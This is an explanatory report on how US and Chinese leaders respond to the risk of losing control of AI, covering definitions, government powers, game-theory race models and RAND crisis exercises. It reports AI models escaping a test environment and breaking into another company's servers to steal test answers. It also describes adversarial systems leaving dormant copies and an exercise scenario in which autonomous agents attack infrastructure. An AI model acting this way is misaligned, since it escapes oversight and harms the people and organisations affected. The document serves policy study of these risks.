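# How US and Chinese leaders respond to the risk of losing control of AI, and how their rivalry limits restraint

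## What losing control of AI means, and what a head of government can do about it

Losing control of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people cannot reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener raised the possibility in the early decades of computing, but it became a practical question for heads of government only in the 2020s. Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading systems, and the leaders of both countries regard AI as a source of economic and military power. Each leader has to weigh the danger of losing control of a system against the danger of falling behind the other country. The problem is most acute with frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Since September 2026 the Trump administration has called AI in general "super intelligence", or SI. The term includes ordinary AI products and does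 not imply a system that surpasses people.

Definitions of loss of control differ mainly in how bad things have to get. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reserves the term for cases in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". A bill introduced in 2025 by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses a far wider definition, which includes a system that behaves contrary to its instructions. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research group Apollo Research, compared definitions and proposed three grades. "Deviation" is harm that people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, with human extinction as the example. Nothing that had happened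 by December 2026 came near the strict grade. Stix and colleagues warn that loose use of the term will produce false alarms and then scepticism, so a leader who hears it in a briefing needs to ask which grade the speaker means.

The usual explanation for how control could fail is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers did not intend. Developers train a model by rewarding some outputs over others, and can only partly predict what it will learn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. For misalignment to cause a disaster, the system must also be able to defeat attempts to stop it, and people must have deployed it with the access and permissions to do harm.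 In February 2026 the report judged that existing systems showed early signs of the necessary abilities but fell short of them. Models have advanced a good deal since.

### Loss of control, misuse, accident and attack

Loss of control differs from three other dangers in who, if anyone, intended the harm. In misuse, a person intends it, as when a terrorist group asks a model for help in making a pathogen and the model complies. In an attack by one state on another, a government intends it, for example when its hackers use AI to shut down the rival's power grid. In an ordinary accident nobody intends it, and people can correct the fault once they notice it, as when a hospital's AI system recommends a dose from an outdated guideline and the staff switch it off. In a loss of control, AI systems pursue a goal by harmful means that nobody asked them to use. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn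 from Kimi K3* (2026) recounts such a case from July 2026, when OpenAI models under internal test escaped their sealed environment and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test.

These categories sometimes overlap. Someone could deliberately instruct a system to undermine human control, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases in which people passively cede control without resistance from a machine. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates "adversarial" loss of control, in which a system works against the people trying to stop it, from "accidental" loss of control, such as when many AI systems interact faster than anyone can supervise them. The two call for different responses, because breaking a connection may end an accidental case, but an adversarial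 system may adapt or leave dormant copies of itself behind.

Both governments accepted the distinction between misuse and loss of control in 2023, when they signed the Bletchley Declaration. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes its reference to "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control". Leaders can blame misuse on an enemy, often one that Washington and Beijing share. Patricia Kim, in Brookings' 2025 essay collection *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, argues that rogue states and terrorists with AI threaten both powers and should push them to act in parallel. Loss of control, however, may start inside a company that the leader has praised, subsidised and protected. Chatham House points out that the model in the Hugging Face case ran on American chips in an American data centre for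 an American company. Most of the policies then under discussion in Washington, such as a ban on Chinese models, would have done nothing about it, because they restrict who may have AI rather than what the AI does.

In the first hours after an intrusion, Chinese investigators who traced it to an American data centre would have little way of knowing whether American spies had ordered it, a criminal had rented the computers, or a model had acted against its developer's wishes. The American company might not know either. This uncertainty is the main argument for an incident channel, a standing line between two governments for warning each other of serious AI events.

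### The steps open to a leader

Restraint means any deliberate limit on AI development or release, from delaying one model to halting a whole class of training. Most of the steps below are forms of restraint, listed roughly from mildest to strongest, though the last one imposes restraint on others. The steps refer to compute, which is the specialised chips and computing time developers need to train and run AI models, and to export controls, which are government rules on which goods, software or services companies may supply to foreigners.

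| Step | Power in the United States | Power in China |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for information | Invitations to company heads; orders from the Federal Trade Commission to file reports | Summons from any ministry; a 2017 law obliges organisations to assist the intelligence services |
| Require tests | No general federal duty; companies take part in pre-release review voluntarily | Rules of 2023 require a security assessment for public generative AI services that could sway opinion |
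| Delay a release | Political pressure; export controls where foreigners would have access | The Cyberspace Administration can withhold the registration that a public service needs |
| Halt a training run | No statute made for the purpose; pressure, or emergency powers open to challenge in court | Instructions from the Communist Party or a ministry, with little prospect of a court challenge |
| Restrict a whole industry | In practice, an act of Congress | A decision of the Party leadership, which the State Council turns into regulations |
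| Agree limits with a rival | The president alone for an executive agreement; two-thirds of the Senate for a treaty | The Party leadership decides; the legislature's standing committee ratifies treaties |
| Coerce a rival | Chip export controls, sanctions, cyber operations, force | Export controls on rare earths, sanctions, cyber operations, force |

An American president has the most power at the two ends of this ladder and the least in the middle. A Biden executive order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. State law fills some of the gap, as Stix and colleagues note, because California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the incidents that frontier developers must report. A president would have to stretch a general power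 to halt a training run against a company's will, and the courts have limited such attempts before. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. Export controls offer a way around this limit because giving foreign users access to a model counts as an export. The government used them to take two American models off the market in June 2026.

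Xi Jinping, who heads the Party, the state and the armed forces, faces fewer legal obstacles. In July 2021 the Chinese authorities banned companies from making a profit on tutoring in core school subjects, and an industry worth tens of billions of dollars largely collapsed. But that power does not ensure that officials check for the right risks at the right time. Under a 2024 national standard, which Wasil and Durgin translate, providers should treat with caution any model able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but much of the text they quote concerns political content. China's 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public. The formal checks in both China and the United States come at release, but control can fail earlier. The Hugging Face break-in began in a private research environment, before any American pre-release review would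 have started.

Timing matters even more for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A government can delay publication, but once people have downloaded the model, nobody can recall it, because an order to withdraw it affects only those who choose to obey.

Agreements with a rival also vary in strength. An incident channel is a weaker form because it places no limits on either side. Pacing, a stronger form, means slowing frontier development by coordinated steps, without necessarily stopping it. Each side gives up something of value on the understanding that the other will do the same, so pacing depends on verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Verification is harder for AI than for missile silos because training runs take place inside guarded buildings on ordinary-looking computers.

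Gruetzemacher sets out three classes of emergency measure for when prevention fails and a system has already escaped control. The first consists of closer monitoring, isolation and automatic off-switches. In the second, a government shuts down parts of the network and denies the system compute. In the third, it cuts power and industrial production, accepting catastrophic damage to avoid something worse. Cutting power would endanger people on life support, so few leaders would order it on ambiguous evidence. Gruetzemacher advises installing automatic circuit-breakers in advance, like those that halt trading when a stock market falls sharply, because they are politically easy to adopt. Drastic shutdowns, by contrast, need authority at the level of national security.

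### Reasons to act and reasons to wait

The most obvious reason for a leader to act is survival. An AI system that nobody can stop endangers the ruler along with everyone else, and a government could lose its hold on the country well before anybody died. Leaders also have a military reason to act, because commanders have no use for a weapon they may not be able to control. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents pledged to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. R. David Edelman, writing in the Brookings collection, recalls that officials on both sides had suspected the other of moving AI close to nuclear launch decisions. A third reason is fear of blame. After a disaster, voters or Party rivals would ask who had known of the danger, and a leader who had ignored warnings about a domestic company could hardly blame another country.

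But leaders also fear losing a lead. Race dynamics are the pressure on each competitor to cut safety work or avoid delay because a rival may not hold back, and they can operate even when both sides would prefer to go slower. The prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors, raises the stakes because a lead of a few months could grow into a gap that the loser never closes. Chinese leaders may see less at stake in that contest. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that Chinese policymakers aim to make use of AI, not to reach artificial general intelligence, a system with human-level ability across most tasks (Chan 2026). Some Chinese developers have other ambitions.

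Markets and the desire for growth also discourage leaders from restraining AI. When the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how close it had come to American models, American technology stocks lost billions of dollars in value. A leader who deliberately held back domestic companies would have to expect similar losses.

A leader who doubts the evidence has a reasonable case for waiting, because experts disagree about the risk. Some think AI could plausibly cause human extinction. Others think that AI systems will never acquire the abilities this would require, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Leaders may also get no clear signal of when to act. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that control will erode gradually, across many economic and administrative decisions.

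Distrust of the people giving the warnings adds to the doubt, because those who know most about frontier models also sell them. After the Hugging Face break-in, some critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to advertise its product's power. Ryan Hass of Brookings observes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has often invoked the race with China when seeking incentives or relief from regulation. The US and Chinese governments trust each other's warnings even less, because each can see the other's concern for safety as a plan to slow it down.

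The two sets of reasons also differ in whom they affect and when. Restraint immediately hurts companies and share prices in the leader's own country. Its benefit is avoiding a later disaster, which helps the rival too.

### Models, chips and open weights in December 2026

The United States is ahead of China in AI, but how far ahead is harder to say. In late November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra above other models, including new Chinese ones, on a test of 206 tasks in fields from chip design to law. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In April 2026, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an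 October report in the state newspaper China Daily, gives the gap as around 3 percent, the lowest on record.

These figures measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. For example, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, beat the best American models in one ranking of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But it did worse when British and American government testers tried it on computer attacks. In UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it never achieved full control of the target program in 41 attempts, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. The second result is more relevant to loss of control, because a system needs skills of that kind to break out of confinement.

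The American advantage is much larger in chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power in the leading AI chips sold in recent years, and that their share had been falling. Five American companies owned 71 percent of the compute that Epoch AI tracks. Developers rent much of their compute, so ownership is an imperfect measure of use, but spending also suggests a large American advantage. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

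China is strongest in open-weight models, which most large American developers choose not to release. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models from any country have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. For computer attacks, the British government's AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). Dangerous abilities that an American company keeps behind safeguards can therefore become freely available within about six months.

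American analysts disagree about whether chip export controls work. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, takes the remaining gap between American and Chinese AI as proof that they do. Hass, writing a year earlier, thought that they had mostly spurred China towards self-reliance. The evidence fits a more modest view, that Chinese developers have far less compute but are still only months behind. If an American president held back frontier models for a year while Chinese developers carried on at their current pace, the US would lose its lead. But Chinese developers may depend on American models for some of their progress. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distillation, or training its model on the outputs of Anthropic's, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide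 margin* finds some support for this in the uneven test results of Kimi, Moonshot's model. If he is right, an American pause would slow Moonshot as well.

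## Why two states may race although both would prefer to slow down

Two governments can both want AI development to slow down and still both speed it up, because neither controls what the other does. Researchers usually study this problem with game theory, which reduces a conflict to a few players, their possible moves, and the value each player puts on every possible outcome. Theorists who have applied it to AI disagree about what drives a race between the United States and China. Some think each state gains by racing whatever the other does, so each would cheat on an agreement if it could do so undetected. Others think each state races only because it expects the other to race, and would stop if it were sure the other would too.

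### An illustrative game

The numbers in this example are invented to show the logic, and nobody has measured the real ones. Each state can race, meaning that it develops frontier AI as fast as it can, or hold back. Ending up level with the rival is worth 60 points to a state. A sole lead is worth 100, trailing is worth 20, and a catastrophe such as a permanent loss of control is worth 0 to both. The chance of catastrophe is p if both states race, half of p if only one does, and zero if neither does. With p at 20 percent, the states can expect these points on average:

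| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 60 each | US 18, China 90 |
| US races | US 90, China 18 | 48 each |

If American leaders expect China to hold back, racing gives them 90 points (a 90 percent chance of 100) instead of 60. If they expect China to race, racing gives them 48 instead of 18. They do better by racing either way, and so do the Chinese leaders. Both states therefore race and expect 48 points each, when they could have had 60 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

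The dilemma persists until the danger becomes extreme. If the rival holds back, racing is worth 100(1 − p/2) and holding back is worth 60. If the rival races, racing is worth 60(1 − p) and holding back is worth 20(1 − p/2). In both cases, racing is worth more whenever p is below 0.8. At p = 0.79, both states would still race, although each could then expect fewer than 13 points.

An agreement can change this if each side has a good enough chance of catching the other cheating. If a state that catches its rival starts racing too, a cheat gets 60(1 − p) when caught and 100(1 − p/2) when not. Cheating is then worse on average than keeping the agreement when d, the chance of being caught, is greater than (40 − 50p)/(40 + 10p).

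| Chance of catastrophe if both race | Points for a cheat nobody catches | Points for a cheat the rival catches | Detection needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97.5 | 57 | about 93% |
| 20% | 90 | 48 | about 71% |
| 40% | 80 | 36 | about 45% |

So the more dangerous the leaders think a race is, the less verification their agreement needs. Good evidence of danger can make up for mediocre inspection, but only if it convinces both governments. If American leaders put p at 40 percent and Chinese leaders put it at 5 percent, American inspectors need a 93 percent chance of catching China, however worried Washington is. The example also optimistically assumes that inspectors never accuse an honest state and that they catch a cheating one early enough for the other side to catch up. If the cheating state kept a head start, the required detection rate would be higher.

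The value of trailing also matters. If it rises from 20 to 40, perhaps because the leader shares the benefits of its AI, nothing changes for p below 0.5, but for p between 0.5 and 0.8 a state facing a racer does better to hold back. At p = 0.6, joining the race would give it 24 points, while trailing gives it 28. Racing is still the better reply to a rival that holds back, so the game becomes the one that W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* calls Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. A race between both states is no longer stable, and mutual restraint is not stable either. Each government now has a reason to convince the other that it will never stop racing, so that the other holds back.

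In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose a way to make trailing in a technology race more attractive. The leading state shares some of its discoveries, and in return the lagging state agrees not to pursue one branch of technology. Under some conditions, neither side gains by breaking the pact, so it needs no outside enforcer. US leaders would still be hard to persuade, because Washington has spent years trying to keep advanced technology out of China.

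### How racers trade safety for speed

In the example above, a state chooses only whether to race, but real developers can also choose how careful to be while racing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice, and much later work builds on its model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

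Two quantities determine how much risk the teams take. When the first, µ, is large, differences in skill mostly decide the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety. The second, enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. More enmity always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too.

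Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk of disaster can rise when teams know more about their capabilities. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The risk is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if both know both capabilities.

If a team knows nothing about its position, cutting safety slightly improves its chance of winning but adds danger in all the cases where it would have won anyway. With these numbers, that is not worth the risk. Once teams know their own strength, the weak ones cut safety. When everyone's strength is public, the leader's choice depends on the gap between the first and second teams. The second team can overtake only by setting its safety below the leader's by more than that gap, so the leader lowers its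 own safety until undercutting it would be too dangerous to be worthwhile. At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level equals the size of the gap. A leader that is ahead by 0.25 chooses a safety level of 0.25 and runs a 75 percent risk of disaster, while one that is ahead by 1 or more can choose complete safety.

However, public information can be safer than secrecy when enmity is low and cutting corners helps a lot. With two teams and both quantities at 0.5, for example, the risk is 67 percent if everyone knows everything and 78 percent if each team knows only about itself. Secrecy also makes agreements harder. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms facing a common danger. This is compatible with *Racing to the Precipice*, where the teams have no agreement to monitor.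 A state that is already racing may be tempted to gamble if it learns that a rival is close behind, but a state that has promised to slow down needs such information to check that the other is keeping its word.

The model also gives the teams no option to stop, so one of them always builds the AI, whether carefully or carelessly. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds the option to wait. Two states learn about a dangerous technology and advance, partly by chance, through three levels of knowledge. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival as well. A state that reaches the third level has mastered the technology and can use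 it safely. This model assumes that a disaster is always worse than losing the race.

Making a technology safer can therefore make the race more dangerous. In one numerical example from Stafford and colleagues, enmity is low and one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster, there is an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither state wants to change alone) in which both states wait. They would deploy only if the laggard caught up, and then only the safer version. If research lowers the risk to between 17 and 20 percent, the leader starts to deploy the weaker version, and both states will use the most powerful one if they draw level. Below about 17 percent, they always deploy the most powerful version they have. Each use is safer than before, but the states now use the technology at every stage instead of waiting, so the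 overall chance of disaster rises. It falls again only if the technology becomes much safer still.

The same thing can happen in the illustrative game. Lowering p from 85 to 75 percent crosses the threshold below which both states race, and their expected points fall from 60 to 15. The result is awkward for people who want American and Chinese scientists to share safety research, usually the least controversial form of cooperation. But it applies mainly when fear is already holding the states back. Bitter rivals may be using their most powerful systems anyway, in which case making those systems safer reduces the danger. That seems closer to the situation in 2026, when companies in both countries were releasing new frontier models every few months.

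It is also unclear whether a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. A hostile laggard within reach of the leader is willing to take safety risks, but becomes more careful if it draws level. In 2026 China had competitive models but much less compute than the United States, so it may be a laggard within reach. If so, export controls that keep China just behind could encourage the risk-taking that Washington fears. It is much harder to judge how hostile the Chinese leadership is in the model's sense.

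### The argument that leaders face a trust problem

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) sets out the alternative to the prisoner's dilemma, beginning with Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, so he leaves only if he fears that someone else will. The hunt has two stable outcomes, everyone cooperating or everyone chasing rabbits, and which one they reach depends on how confident they are that the others will stay.

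This is the trust problem, or trust dilemma. Neither state would want to cheat on a rival that was keeping its word, but the two still need to reassure each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a state that is certain of its rival's restraint has a good chance to win by cheating.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks, would be a trust problem. They grant the assumptions of those who want America to race, which are that superintelligence will give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and care above all about survival. But any system that could overpower a nuclear-armed state could also destroy its owner if control failed. To gain so large an advantage, it would probably have to improve very quickly, leaving little time to work out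 how to control it. A rival that saw the system coming might go to war to stop it. Even if control held, the few people in charge of the system could overturn their own country's democracy. A state that recognized these dangers would not want to build superintelligence, even if it could be sure of getting there first.

In an example from Katzke and Futerman, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state does better by holding back if it sees more than about an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. They conclude that verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

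That conclusion depends on the score of 2 points for winning alone, which makes it hardly better than a race between both states and much worse than no race. Leaders who trust their own companies to keep control of the system would score winning alone much higher, and if they scored it above 10, they would again face a prisoner's dilemma. The argument is also weaker for a government that sees AI as a source of growth and ordinary military advantage. Katzke and Futerman themselves think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because AI's civilian and military uses are so hard to tell apart.

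They also say that caring about survival does not guarantee restraint. In one of their examples, American leaders think that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control. The leaders also think that if America abstains, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which they consider as bad as losing control. They will therefore build it unless someone persuades them that the chance of China going ahead is below 10 percent.

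In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), a researcher at AI Impacts, shows that the same rules can lead to either kind of game, depending on the level of danger. In this example, a state that builds AI loses 1 unit. If anyone builds it, there is some chance of doom, in which case everybody loses 10. If the world survives, a state that built AI alone takes 10 from the state that did not. When the chance of doom is below 45 percent, these rules produce a prisoner's dilemma. From 45 to 90 percent, they produce a trust problem, in which each state wants to do whatever the other does. Above 90 percent, no state would build AI even if its rival did.

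Part of the reason is that in this game one builder endangers the world as much as two. The illustrative game gives a similar result under the same assumption. If the chance of catastrophe is p whether one state races or both do, then for p above 40 percent a state does better to hold back when its rival holds back, but it still does better to race when its rival races. The assumption makes sense if the first system to pass some threshold causes the disaster. If each additional project brings its own chance of an accident, the danger grows with the number of racers, as in the original example, so a state that holds back alone still makes catastrophe somewhat less likely.

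Even when doom is fairly unlikely, a state may do better not to match a racing rival. Grace describes a second model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and half the value of one side's safety work carries over to the other. In one example, an AI built without safety work has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and another 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future, and the rival puts everything into speed. The best reply is to put everything into safety, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance of winning with an unsafe AI. Whether this would work with China depends on whether Chinese developers would adopt American safety methods without taking more risks in response, as Stafford and colleagues warn they might.

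*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) fits both readings into one model. Each of two states either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of experts. The main variable is the harm from losing control, measured as a multiple of the value of winning safely. The model's formulas imply that two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty will both race if that multiple is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 they face a trust problem, and above 8.9 each will pause whatever the other does. If the loser still gets 30 percent of the winner's benefit, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

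When one state is ahead, the model also allows an outcome in which the leading state pauses, because it is confident of winning and afraid of catastrophe, while the lagging state races because it sees a chance to overtake. American opponents of a pause worry about this outcome. Roussel and colleagues are still fairly hopeful, because they think the perceived harm from losing control is growing. Their evidence is open letters, opinion polls, safety summits and the Biden executive order that Donald Trump later rescinded. This is better evidence of what researchers and the public think than of what Trump or Xi Jinping thinks.

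### The beliefs that decide which game it is

In all these models, leaders' choices depend on how likely they think a catastrophe is and whether they think winning would be safe. A president who expects American companies to control whatever they build will see a large prize in racing while China holds back, and will be tempted to do so however much they trust China. Cheating offers much less to a president who thinks the winner would probably lose control too.

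Whether a state races also depends on how bad it would be to come second. Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else, because a state that can survive being cheated has time to wait and see. He gives the example of the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, in which opponents of a crash programme believed the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe.

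James Fearon, in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that even a very advanced AI would not let a state safely attack a nuclear-armed rival, because the rival could hide and disperse its weapons and the attacker could not be confident of disarming it. If he is right, coming second in AI would harm a state but not threaten its survival. Karl Mueller cautions in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are correct. Kyle Chan told Congress that Chinese leaders care more about using AI than about reaching human-level AI first. If so, they may fear coming second less than American leaders do.

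Finally, each government has to guess what the other will do, and a government that wrongly expects a race can cause one by preparing for it. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about whether to build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It covered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but not if neither did, and it recommended building. American officials who assume that China will race whatever the United States does leave out the same possibility. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes rivals more likely to race, so a state cannot treat the other's decision as independent of its own.

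The fact that companies and governments are racing does not show that racing is in their interest. Grace returned to this point in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), where she imagines several cities, each hurrying to drag a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies do the same. Each horse may hold treasure or hostile soldiers. A city learns nothing about what is inside its horse by watching the other cities pull theirs.

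The prisoner's dilemma seems to describe how leaders behaved up to late 2026 better than a trust problem does, because few of them acted as though a catastrophe was likely or a lead was worthless. A serious incident could raise their estimate of the danger enough to turn the rivalry into a trust problem, in which diplomacy could achieve much more. In the meantime, an agreement would need strong verification.

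Repetition could also help. When two players expect to play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, each can punish the other's cheating in the next round, and Jervis notes that the game then comes to resemble a stag hunt. The threat of punishment works for limits on things like yearly spending or the release of ordinary models. It works much less well if leaders think recursive self-improvement will give someone a permanent lead, because there might be no later chance to punish cheating.

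### Companies, voters and other countries

Most of these models treat the United States and China as if each were one person making a choice. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) does so explicitly. It leaves out companies' tactics and assumes that governments guide the pace of development. It also assumes that exactly one country will build artificial general intelligence, so the players can choose between a normal pace and a reckless one, but not whether to build it. If being first is worth more than the added risk, both countries go faster. If the risk outweighs that benefit, they may still go faster, but cooperation becomes more stable.

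Companies set much of the pace. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another as well as with China, and would continue to do so even if China stopped. Miles Brundage argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that commercial rivalry already leads companies to cut corners on safety. To keep a promise to Beijing, an American president would first have to use limited legal authority to restrain several powerful companies at home. But having only a few companies involved can also make coordination easier. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggest that leading states and companies could form a kind of cartel that enforces common standards and rewards members with access to lucrative markets.

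Domestic politics also affects what each leader stands to gain from slowing down. Roussel and colleagues mention the four-year American presidential cycle, which can make a policy attractive to the ruling party even when it harms the country in the long run. If a slowdown reduces growth this year and prevents a disaster ten years from now, the president who orders it bears the loss and a successor gets the benefit. Xi has no fixed date for leaving office, so he may have more reason to care about a distant disaster. Neither leader can bind his successor. Jervis lists this as a difficulty that states face but Rousseau's hunters don't, since a rival that is sincere today may have a different leader tomorrow.

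A deal between two states also leaves out everyone else. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, going from two teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60 percent when no team knows its own or any other team's capability and the other settings are the same as before. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a survey that found 72 projects aiming at artificial general intelligence in 37 countries in 2020, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could have afforded a frontier model, so for now a deal between Washington and Beijing would cover most of the danger, though cheaper computing and open-weight models could change that.

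The models also assume that the players calculate correctly, which people under pressure often fail to do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Unsafe development brought faster progress and more money immediately, but each unsafe choice added to that player's own risk, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Appetite for risk alone did not explain the unsafe choices, because players also responded to their opponent's moves and to the fear of falling behind. Early choices tended to set the pattern for later ones. The players were not heads of government and their unsafe choices endangered only themselves, so the experiment is weak evidence about US and Chinese leaders, but it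 does suggest that the first few moves in a crisis could matter a good deal.

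## Exercises in which officials face an AI out of control

In a crisis exercise, organisers assign official roles to a small group of people, describe an emergency and ask what they would do. Nothing real is at stake, but some of the players have held similar jobs in government.

The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that has advised the American government since the early Cold War, runs a series of exercises on advanced AI called Infinite Potential. A session lasts two hours and needs no preparation, so RAND can repeat it with many different groups. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 sessions in about a year, across nine scenarios. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number in the hundreds.

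### The Robot Insurgency scenario

One of the nine scenarios deals directly with loss of control. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran it four times over two months beginning in spring 2025, and describe the runs in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. In each run, 11 to 14 players played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet members and agency heads who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator acted as the national security adviser.

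The players first learn of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power plants. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks are coming in from around the world. Nobody knows who is behind it. The players discuss what to recommend to the president, and the story jumps ahead a week. Investigators have confirmed that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals. This is at least a bounded loss of control on the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed.

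Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US officials, including former deputy secretaries. All 11 players in the fourth run had government experience, but only six of the 39 in the first three runs did, and most of the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Much of the evidence about officials therefore comes from a single two-hour session. Still, Smith and colleagues report many of the same reactions in all four runs, so the analysts and officials seem to have seen the problem similarly.

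### Who was behind the attack

In every run, the players tried to work out who was responsible, and whether China was involved, before they chose a response. Their suspicion of China is weak evidence of how real officials would react unprompted, because the government in the scenario was considering military options against "implicated state actors". The actions they would have taken against each suspect are more informative.

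The players considered a Chinese attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would have to work with China immediately to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading. The players recognised that they could not do all of this at once, since a government can hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking it for close technical cooperation.

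Misidentifying the attacker would be dangerous whether it was China or a rogue AI system. If Washington blamed China for a rogue system's attack, the two governments would prepare for war while the AI agents kept spreading. If it blamed a rogue system for a Chinese attack, American officials might share details of their damaged networks with China. Waiting for better evidence is also hard, because the players said the prospect of further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses.

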